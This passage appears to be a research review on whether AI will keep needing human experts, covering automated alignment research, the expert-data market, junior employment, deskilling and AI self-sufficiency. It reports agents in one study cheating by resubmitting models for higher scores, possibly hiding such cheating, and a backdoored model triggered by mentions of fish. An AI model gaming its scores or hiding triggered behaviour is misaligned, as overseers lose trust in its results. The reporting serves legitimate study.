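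The argument for recording alignment researchers in particular was that the recordings would mostly help alignment, whereas better general research tools would also speed up work on AI capabilities. A model that learned mainly by imitation would also need fewer human ratings, so it would have less chance to learn how to exploit them. It would probably level off near the ability of the researchers it imitated, but developers could run large numbers of fast copies.

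The plan resembles Meta's keystroke programme, except that the researchers would volunteer. It has the same limits, since a screen recording may show a researcher closing a document after two minutes but not why she closed it.

### Research that no experiment can check

Carlsmith lists scarce data among the reasons why automation might fail, since a young field has few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. He discusses evaluation at greater length. A developer who can't tell good research from bad will have trouble training a model to produce it, and may end up with a model that plays to the developer's own biases. How serious this is depends on how people can check the work:

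| Kind of research | How people check it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A measured quantity improves | Making a model cheat on its tasks less often |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Tracing the internal steps behind a model's misleading explanation |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Working out how future systems could become dangerous |

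Research is conceptual in this sense if there is no way to test it, whatever kind of thinking it involves. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research here, because people could check it with mathematics and observations. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker one in fields like philosophy and futurism, where disagreements persist. He finds current models decent at philosophy, and they would not have to wait for experiments, so he does not conclude that machines will be bad at conceptual work.

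Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental research first and using it to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other specialities would then try to reach those results with the model's help, using various methods of checking its claims. A method that worked there might also work on questions nobody has answered yet. He admits that such trials are harder to run in fields like philosophy, which have fewer agreed answers to withhold.

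### Grading how a machine changes its mind

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, Josh Clymer takes on the harder case, where developers want AI's help because they don't know how to do the research themselves. He responds to the objection that a model that learns from their judgements will repeat their mistakes and make them sound convincing. He attributes this objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth and summarises it as "garbage-in, garbage-out".

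Clymer's answer is to grade how an agent improves its beliefs, without asking whether it ends up agreeing with the grader. His procedure is roughly this:

1. The developer gives agents research questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment.
2. The graders score whether an agent identified the important uncertainties and how it responded to evidence.
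3. The developer trains several agents under slightly different conditions, to reduce the influence of any one grader's bias.
4. These agents research and debate the questions that the developer cares about, such as whether to release a new model.

A grader can often judge research without knowing the answer. Suppose an agent predicts that a training method will work, sees it fail in three well-run experiments, and reports the same confidence as before. It has reasoned badly even if the method turns out to work.

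Clymer accepts that the plan fails if the agents are seriously misaligned, for instance if they pursue approval over truth. He also wants developers to test the plan. They could train the agents only on text written through 2020 and see whether they make the main discoveries of the following years. This test would be demanding, but also expensive, because the developer would have to train a separate model for it.

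Critics objected in the comments that the errors to worry about are too subtle for graders to notice, and that an agent could tell original research from work that people know how to grade. Clymer replied to the first objection that agents trained to look for subtle flaws would find them, insofar as people can recognise such flaws during training. The second is harder to answer, because the plan relies on habits learned on easy questions carrying over to hard ones. In experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker teacher's lessons carried over much better for some tasks than for others.

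### Ten failures with a score

Agents can already do useful alignment research when a computer can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs) and reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a goal).

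Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents could see each other's results, and they repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

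The score was the share of the gap to perfection that the training closed. If a model went from 0.6 to 0.9 on a test where 1 is perfect, the method had closed $0.3/0.4$, or 75%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve results on every test to score above zero. The best method for each failure closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's results on another test that the agents never saw.

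For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. They produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Five agents would cost about $128 in model usage over that time, at about $4 per agent-hour and not counting the chips, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

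Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing their scores, while the agents did so constantly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so part of the lead is luck. For example, if all 150 methods really closed 40% of the gap and each measurement was typically off by 5 points, the best would appear to close about 53%. Chen and colleagues also concede that the strongest researchers at leading laboratories might have done better.

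In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents evidently didn't need an expert to tell them where to start. But people had chosen the ten failures, and all the runs drew on the same survey of published research, so the agents were already using a great deal of human knowledge. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed the approach of a single 2023 paper. One run without the survey scored 20.7%, compared with 29.4% with it.

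The agents sometimes cheated. After each run, an automatic monitor flagged suspicious behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the flagged behaviour and confirmed 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that the paper reports as successes came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more focused on reward might hide its cheating better.

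They also tried the approach on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A weaker model can therefore do some of this teaching, at least for faults that people already know how to measure.

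### Predicting which proposal a researcher prefers

Choosing what to study comes before any of this, and no computer can score the choice. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models can predict which of two research proposals an experienced safety researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each group of proposals independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

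To begin with, the researchers hardly agreed at all. The table gives how often they preferred the same proposal, where 50% is what coin tosses would produce:

| Judgements | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those made with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Discussion helped only when the researcher ended up confident. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores for these pairs agreed with the first researcher's preference 77% of the time, which serves as an estimate of human accuracy.

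The models scored between about 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, and Baig and colleagues describe every other model as within the range of chance. Even the 60% could be luck, because if all 19 models on the paper's chart had guessed at random on all 92 pairs, the best would be expected to score about 60%. But Fable 5 may have had some real ability, since it improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

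Baig and colleagues also tried to teach the models by showing them some of the researchers' other preferences. This helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5. The models' explanations suggest that they often learned shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Such shortcuts may raise test scores, but they won't help the models judge a proposal that uses a new technique.

Some of the models' errors came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although their instructions, like the researchers', said not to focus on this. This may be easy to fix. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that shared a question. There were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three more correct answers.

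### Reconstructing published research

Another way to test research judgement is to hide part of a successful study and see whether a model comes up with it. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 152 papers from ICLR, a leading AI conference. At each stage, the agent started with what the human researchers had: earlier papers and a general direction for the idea, the finished idea for the experiments, and the results for the write-up. A language model then scored the agent's work against a checklist drawn from the real paper, giving each element 1 if it was present, 0.5 if it partly matched and 0 if it was missing.

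| Stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| Research idea, best attempt for each paper | 0.29 |
| Research idea, all attempts | 0.15 |
| Experiment design | 0.36 |
| Writing the paper | 0.65 |

The agents did better when people had already done more of the research. In the idea stage, their best attempts fully matched 42% of the checklist items about the problem, but only 12% of those about the method. Si and colleagues examined 20 of the agents' ideas by hand and found that 17 mainly combined parts of the papers supplied, which none of the corresponding human ideas did.

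The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5 because its training ended before the papers appeared. Newer models may do better. It is also hard to say what a good score would be, because two capable human teams with the same reading list would often come up with different ideas, and each would score badly against the other's paper.

A smaller test from July 2026 had the same difficulty. Seven models were given only the main finding from each of four AI safety papers and could propose up to 64 follow-up experiments each. Together, they proposed all eight of one paper's hidden experiments, but only two of another's seven. The second paper showed that a model trained partly on poisonous fish recipes can behave well until a question mentions fish or the sea. The five experiments that no model proposed connected this finding to a separate training technique. Some of the models' suggestions were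 reasonable, such as having someone search for the trigger without seeing the training data. A low score on this kind of test can therefore mean that the model has poor judgement, or that the paper's experiments were an unusual choice.

### From well-defined tasks to whole projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by asking experts to review what the agents had done. They took two research questions from unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, another AI conference, so that the agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering and wrote two papers. The researchers behind the original submissions reviewed and rejected both. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

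Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The reviewers also had their own answers in mind, which may have made them hard to please. But the result fits the other tests, where agents were much better at carrying out research than at deciding what was worth doing or believing.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents mostly wrote code, ran evaluations, monitored experiments and fixed infrastructure, and did little high-level planning.

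The intervention figure covers the previous six months, so it may already be too high for the newest models. It also counts only tasks that succeeded, and an intervention could be anything from supplying a password, which takes no research judgement, to pointing out that an experiment tests the wrong thing, which does. A laboratory that recorded the reason for each intervention would learn much more about what its researchers still contribute. OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that Fortune (2026) describes as able to set its own research questions.

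### Whether researchers' agreement is the right target

A model that predicted researchers' preferences perfectly could give feedback on proposals in their place, which is one of the uses that Baig and colleagues have in mind. It would also reproduce the researchers' mistakes. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that each researcher picks it with probability $p$, and that their mistakes are independent. Two researchers then agree with probability

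$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

The value of $p$ is about 0.87 for the 77% agreement on the final pairs and about 0.62 for the 53% agreement before discussion. A flawless judge would therefore score only about 87% on the final pairs, and a model that scored 100% would be wrong on about 13% of them. If the researchers share some mistaken beliefs, the true values of $p$ are lower, because shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy.

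Whether a model should learn to side with the majority depends on why the researchers disagree. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
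| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings and ignorance of earlier work account for about a quarter of the disagreements. In these cases a model should learn from whichever researcher read the proposal properly and knew the literature, and it may soon do both better than people. Disagreements about what matters most are more like the plant managers' dispute over crooked labels, because more evidence may not settle them and someone has to choose.

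When researchers expect different results, it is better for a model to learn from the one who turns out to be right. A laboratory could record its researchers' predictions about each proposal, run the experiments, and then train a model on the results. Chen and colleagues recommend training models to forecast whether a method will work, so that agents can save expensive experiments for the most promising ideas. Training on experimental results would not help with conceptual research until somebody found a way to test it.

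Even for experimental work, the records would be lopsided, because laboratories mostly run the projects their researchers like. If the researchers are wrong to dismiss some kind of idea, no result will show it, and a model trained on the results will probably dismiss such ideas too. To find out whether its researchers are wrong, a laboratory would have to run a few of the proposals they had rejected.

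## Demand for expert teachers and the supply of them

A developer can find out what an expert's teaching adds by training one copy of a model with it and another without it. Outsiders rarely see the results, but they can see roughly how much developers spend on teachers. That spending has grown very fast, and people who sell the teaching cite the growth as evidence that AI will keep needing human knowledge.

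Mercor is the company with the most published figures. It began in 2023 as a recruitment tool and now hires lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to train and test models for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile written for investors, estimates annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue times twelve) of $34.6 million at the end of 2024, $760 million a year later, $2 billion in June 2026 and $3 billion at the end of October. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's July report on a Mercor financial document, gives revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, which roughly fits Sacra's estimates.

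Growth seems to have slowed a little. From December to June, annualised revenue rose 2.6 times. At that pace it would have reached about $3.8 billion by the end of October.

Contractors receive about two-thirds of the revenue, or roughly $410 million in those six months. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that more than five million experts in the company's network are "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Split evenly among five million people, $410 million is $82 each for the half-year. At an assumed $100 an hour, it would pay about 4,000 people to work full time over that period. The five million are probably people who have signed up, most of whom have had little or no work. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reported that Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025.

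Its rivals disclose less. In July 2025, Reuters reported that Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million for Scale AI, a better-known competitor.

Foody also claims that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve, which suggests a growing shortage of experts. There is clearly no general shortage of people willing to do the work. Mint describes people who turned to Mercor because they couldn't find other work, including a motoring journalist laid off after more than 20 years. Particular specialists may well be scarce. Mercor offered dermatologists up to $250 an hour and poets up to $150, but video editors at most $45. A growing shortage of dermatologists should raise their rate from year to year, but a single advertised maximum can't show whether that is happening.

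### From labels to problems that models fail

Teaching AI systems used to be simple, low-paid work. In the late 2000s, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues built ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures, by paying tens of thousands of people online to confirm what each picture showed. As late as 2021, a contractor for OpenAI paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text, according to a *Time* investigation.

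Developers now want help teaching AI systems legal reasoning, medical analysis and difficult coding. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had laid off about 500 general annotators and planned to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. The shift to specialists isn't complete everywhere. The video editor Mint interviewed spent her time captioning clips and rating generated videos, and joked that she was training AI to take her job.

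A specialist typically writes a problem that the current model gets wrong, along with the right answer or a rubric. Such problems have become hard to find in subjects with clear answers. In May 2025, about 30 mathematicians met in Berkeley, where they were offered $7,500 for each problem they wrote that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. *Scientific American* reported that they found ten. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test that drew on specialists in many fields, contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models would get wrong, and about 13,000 succeeded. The models in both cases were much weaker than those of late 2026.

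As models improve, experts' mistakes also make up a larger share of the problems that models appear to fail. Suppose that 5 of every 100 problems experts write have a wrong official answer, and that a model appears to fail all five. If the model solves half of the other 95, about 10% of its apparent failures are the experts' errors. If it solves 95% of them, the share rises to about 51%. This has probably happened already. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it examined in *Humanity's Last Exam* had official answers that conflicted with published research. A developer therefore has to pay a second expert to check the first expert's work.

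All this makes each useful problem more expensive. If a problem takes two hours to write at $150 an hour and the model fails half of the problems, each usable one costs $600. If the model fails only one in twenty, each usable one costs $6,000. Spending could rise tenfold without the model learning any more than before.

### Why high spending fits both readings

Even with constant prices, a boom in spending is compatible with every expert having only a short time to teach. Suppose there are 800 specialities, and teaching a model one of them costs $10 million in the first year and $5 million in the second. Developers begin with a few specialities and add more each year. The table compares total spending if the teaching then ends with spending if each speciality goes on costing $5 million a year:

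| Year | Specialities started | Spending if teaching ends after two years | Spending if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $0.50 billion | $0.50 billion |
| 2 | 150 | $1.75 billion | $1.75 billion |
| 3 | 300 | $3.75 billion | $4.00 billion |
| 4 | 300 | $4.50 billion | $5.50 billion |
| 5 | 0 | $1.50 billion | $4.00 billion |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | $4.00 billion |

The totals are identical in the first two years and too close in the third for an outsider to tell apart. Mercor's 2026 revenue could fit either column.

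Repeat demand within one speciality would show whether its experts still have much to teach AI models. Suppose a developer bought 10,000 hours of dermatologists' time in 2025. If it buys as many in 2027, and its model improves as much per hour, dermatologists still have plenty to teach. If it spends the money on experts in tax law and geology instead, they may not. The reported figures divide Mercor's revenue by type of customer rather than speciality, so they can't be used to tell which is happening.

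Even repeat purchases don't necessarily show that a model still has more to learn from experts. A developer needs new test questions after old ones have leaked into training data, so it may keep hiring dermatologists to test a model that has nothing left to learn from them. New drugs also create new things to teach, but this lasting need is much smaller than the need to teach the whole subject. Purchases can also stop for reasons unrelated to learning. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July.

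### The long tail of expertise

Foody argues that demand will last because expertise includes a great many narrow specialties. He writes that the United States alone has more than 800 occupations, and that each includes work on which nobody has tested the models yet. He adds that professional work requires two kinds of knowledge that no model inherently has: how people do a task, and how a particular company does it under its own systems, policies and standards. Mercor offers to write tests based on a customer's actual work and to train models to pass them.

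Foody sells this service, and he made the argument while announcing that his company had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. Both are reasons to check the argument against evidence other than the company's growth.

His two kinds of knowledge lead to different forecasts. A list of 800 occupations is finite, and better models may need fewer lessons for each one. In OpenAI's experiments with weak teachers, five correct examples sometimes worked as well as a full training set. Demand for knowledge of how a particular company works is more likely to last, because companies keep changing their systems and policies. But the company's own staff have that knowledge, and a dermatologist has no special knowledge of a hospital she has never worked in.

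Mercor's forecasts to investors, as 茄子 reports them, look like a plan for weaker demand from the leading AI developers. Companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, supplied 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. Mercor expects their share to fall below a third by 2030 as it sells more to start-ups and large firms. It also expects its gross margin to rise from 33% to 56%, which would leave at most 44% of revenue for contractors. If experts were becoming scarcer, they could normally ask for a larger share. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds copies of business software for agents to practise in, and this practice may replace some human feedback. This doesn't mean Mercor expects to need fewer experts in total, since a smaller share of a much larger business could still be more work.

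### Text that people write for free

Developers also teach AI systems with text that people publish for other reasons. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it all up sometime between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing as before. In 2022, they had expected high-quality text to run out by 2026.

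Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025, some of it written by earlier Qwen models. Qwen3's total is about 12% of Epoch's central estimate of 300 trillion, which the largest training sets would reach in late 2027 if they kept growing 2.4 times a year. But the leading American developers don't publish their totals, and they have also turned to synthetic data, reinforcement learning and paid experts, so the date matters less than it seemed to in 2024.

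People also keep adding to the stock of public knowledge, but AI may reduce how much they add. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites evidence that programmers have posted less on the question site Stack Overflow since chatbots became available, and that something similar has happened on Wikipedia in subjects ChatGPT handles well. A programmer who fixes a strange fault and posts the solution can help thousands of others, but if an AI system fixes it for her privately, other people don't learn how.

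In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case, such as this patient's symptoms. When people make an effort to learn about their own case, they also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares, but nobody rewards them for this. AI gives advice about the case, so people make less effort. In the basic version of the model, the AI adds no general knowledge of its own.

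Let $X_t$ be the precision of general knowledge in period $t$ (one divided by the variance of its errors), $E_t$ what everyone's effort adds, and $\Sigma^2$ how much the world changes between periods. Then

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}}=\frac{1}{X_t+E_t}+\Sigma^2.$$

If $\Sigma^2$ is 0.2 and people add 1.33 each period, knowledge stays level at 2. If AI halves what people add, knowledge falls to 1.74 in the next period and eventually settles at about 1.52, a loss of about a quarter but not a collapse.

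Collapse requires a second effect, in which a loss of general knowledge makes effort less worthwhile, so people try less and general knowledge shrinks further. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this can reduce general knowledge to zero if the elasticity of effort with respect to its reward exceeds 4, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by more than about 4%. Above that threshold, a society that starts with little general knowledge can lose all of it, and once the AI's advice is accurate enough, every society does. Below it, general knowledge does not collapse, but more accurate advice still reduces it, and beyond some level of accuracy it leaves people worse off in the long run. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

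An elasticity of 4 is very high. Most estimates of how much working hours respond to pay are below 1, though effort at learning may respond more. Acemoglu and colleagues think the elasticity is probably lower in fields such as medicine, where the profession requires years of training regardless of the tools available. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) also criticizes the central result for depending on an elasticity nobody measured, and adds that the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge is getting harder to defend. If the model includes some useful synthetic data, knowledge falls to a low level instead of zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model lives without older people to pass on what they know.

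### Fewer beginners

Most experts started out being paid to do routine work, and AI is good at much of that work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen examined American payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest ($0.89/1.10\approx0.81$). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses. Employers had mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

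*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the economists' summary of these results, reports that young people lost ground in occupations that rely on what textbooks and written procedures teach, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. We would expect this pattern if AI had learned the explicit part of a job but not the tacit part. However, the young people missing out on jobs are the ones who would have gone on to acquire that tacit knowledge.

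Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that their figures don't show that AI caused the gap, and it depends a good deal on what else one takes into account. The next table gives the difference in employment growth for ages 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, in a sample of firms that goes back to 2018:

| Adjustment | Shortfall (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
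| None | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

The last figure could easily be chance. Exposed occupations mostly employ graduates, so something other than AI may have hurt graduates, or their degrees may have taught them exactly what AI can now do. The adjustment can't distinguish between these two explanations. The gap is also larger in the payroll data than in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed jobs followed somewhat different trends even before ChatGPT.

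Critics have proposed other causes. Google economists blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026), but adjusting for them barely changes the result, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) analysed records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four countries. Taken separately, exposure to AI and to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires. When they estimated the two effects together, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI mostly disappeared. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Temple University (2026) describes a study by the economist Joshua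 Mask, which found that new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work but found no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

The disagreement isn't settled. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work in the table above, and most of the gap remained. The two teams also studied different outcomes, since one counted young employees and the other measured the junior share of hires. Peter Cappelli, who studies employment, told Fortune (2026) that the remote-work paper measures both remote work and AI only indirectly, and that employers mainly use AI as an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

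Whether AI or remote work kept a beginner out of the office makes little difference at first to the supply of future experts, because she misses the training either way. The cause matters more later, because if it is AI, better AI will probably make the problem worse.

### Who learns from whom

Even if every beginner finds a job, some may learn less than they otherwise would. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Each active expert needs several novices for the routine tasks that machines can't do, so the best experts train all the novices. As a result, average skill rises from one generation to the next.

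If $n$ is the number of novices per expert and $\theta$, between 0 and 1, describes how common exceptional experts are, output in the long run grows each generation by a factor of

$$n^{\theta}.$$

With four novices per expert and $\theta=0.5$, output doubles each generation, and the top quarter of experts do all the training. If machines take over one novice's share of the work, each expert needs only three novices, so the top third of experts must train if all novices are to find places. Output rises immediately because machines do the routine work better. But some novices now learn from experts who would previously have trained nobody, so output grows by only 73% per generation.

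In an ordinary market, ambitious novices could pay to train with a better expert. Ide assumes that they can't, because they have no savings and can't borrow against a skill that no bank can repossess. All they can offer is to work for very low wages, and automation makes their work less useful. Automation can therefore leave people worse off over the generations, even though it raises output immediately.

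The model also allows a better outcome. If automation reduces supervision enough for each expert to run two projects with three novices on each, the best experts train six novices instead of four, and growth speeds up. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the gloomier case better, but he has only anecdotes about graduates taking jobs at less prestigious firms. Testing the model would require tracking which firms and mentors young workers end up with.

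In Ide's model, machines do routine tasks and never acquire the experts' tacit knowledge. That assumption is reasonable for older kinds of automation, but whether it holds for AI is in dispute. If a system could learn a skill from today's experts, output would depend much less on whether anybody trained their successors. People would then be less able to check the system's work, a drawback the model does not include.

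### Skills without practice

People who already have a skill may also lose it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

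The 6-point fall has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but AI may not be the cause. The two periods involved different patients. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. In the later period, doctors using the AI system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also lower than their earlier rate without it. Since such systems usually increase detection, something else had probably changed too. The study doesn't show whether the doctors' detection rate would have recovered after a few weeks without AI.

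A profession can lose a skill if nobody practises it for long enough. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) interviewed people who had worked at the American weapons laboratories. The physics was well known and the designers had powerful computer programs, but they said the work depended on judgement, including about when to trust the programs. New designers developed this judgement over years of working beside experienced ones and comparing their predictions with the results of test explosions. The United States stopped testing in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design work stopped too, and a generation of designers retired without successors, nuclear weapons could in a sense become uninvented.

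They meant that somebody would have to develop the weapons again, which they thought was possible but harder than following a recipe. Their evidence came from earlier programmes. The Soviet Union, for example, had detailed information from a spy at Los Alamos and still took about four years after the war to test a copy of the American bomb. This supports the claim that documents were not enough, but nobody had yet lost the skill when MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, so they were predicting the loss.

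A later case came closer to showing it. Around 2000, the American government decided to refurbish an old warhead that contained a secret material called Fogbank. The factory had last made it in the 1980s, had kept few records, and had lost almost all the staff who knew how to make it. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product was not good enough, and the work fell about a year behind. According to a 2009 Los Alamos account, the old raw material had contained an essential impurity, which modern cleaning removed. The original workers could not have told even a very good interviewer about the impurity, because they had never known about it. The engineers found it by comparing the new material with the old.

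## Estimating how long the dependence will last

An estimate of how long machines will depend on people has to compare how fast machines learn with how fast new knowledge arises. An expert's knowledge can be lost when she retires, as happened at the Fogbank factory, or a machine can learn it while she is still working. New knowledge also keeps arising, and often only people have it at first.

Let $H$ be the needed knowledge that only people hold, $g$ the amount of new knowledge of this kind that arises each year, and $k$ the yearly rate at which machines acquire what is left. Then

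$$\frac{dH}{dt}=g-kH,\qquad H(t)=\frac{g}{k}+\left(H_0-\frac{g}{k}\right)e^{-kt},$$

where $H_0$ is the amount at the start. As time passes, $H$ approaches $g/k$, not zero.

Say that a company's staff know 100 things that its machines need and lack, that 5 more arise each year, and that $k$ is 0.5. The floor is $5/0.5=10$, and after four years $10+90e^{-2}$, or about 22, remain. The numbers are invented and show only which quantities matter. The table compares this case with two changes the company might make:

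| Case | Floor | Left after four years | Items people still pass on each year at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 22 | 5 |
| Machines observe half of the new events first | 5 | 18 | 2.5 |
| Machines learn twice as fast | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Both changes lower the floor to 5, but only earlier observation reduces the work of teaching. Learning twice as fast cuts the average time that only people know an item from two years to one, but somebody still has to teach five items a year.

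Early progress can make the floor look lower than it is. Suppose machines acquire 80 of the 100 items at a rate of 0.6 and the 20 harder ones at a rate of 0.1, and new items arise in the same proportions. The total falls almost as fast as before in the first months, but after four years 30 items remain instead of 22, and the floor is nearly 17 instead of 10. If machines could not acquire some kind of knowledge at all, as Collins suspects of collective knowledge, that part of $H$ would keep growing and there would be no floor.

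A small amount of human-only knowledge can also affect a much larger share of jobs. For example, a company's work might draw on 1,000 items of knowledge, with each job needing 20 of them at random. If 100 of the items are known only to people, about 88% of jobs need a person's knowledge. If that falls to 10 items, or 1% of the total, about 18% of jobs still do.

Neither $g$ nor $k$ will stay constant. AI may speed up changes in products and procedures, which creates more to learn. But when an AI system makes a change, information about it may appear first in the system's own records, including the dispersed facts about time and place that Hayek described.

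### Chip factories without their staff

Making AI systems is a demanding case because it draws on knowledge from mines, power stations and some of the world's most complicated factories. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), a newsletter post by METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems and physical infrastructure that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

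At first, such systems might improve their own software to fit more copies onto existing chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, construct buildings and power stations, and keep all of it in repair. Cotra thinks this might be possible within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks the chance of it happening within 20 years is less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

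One of Lee's reasons is tacit knowledge. He imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details like which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine.

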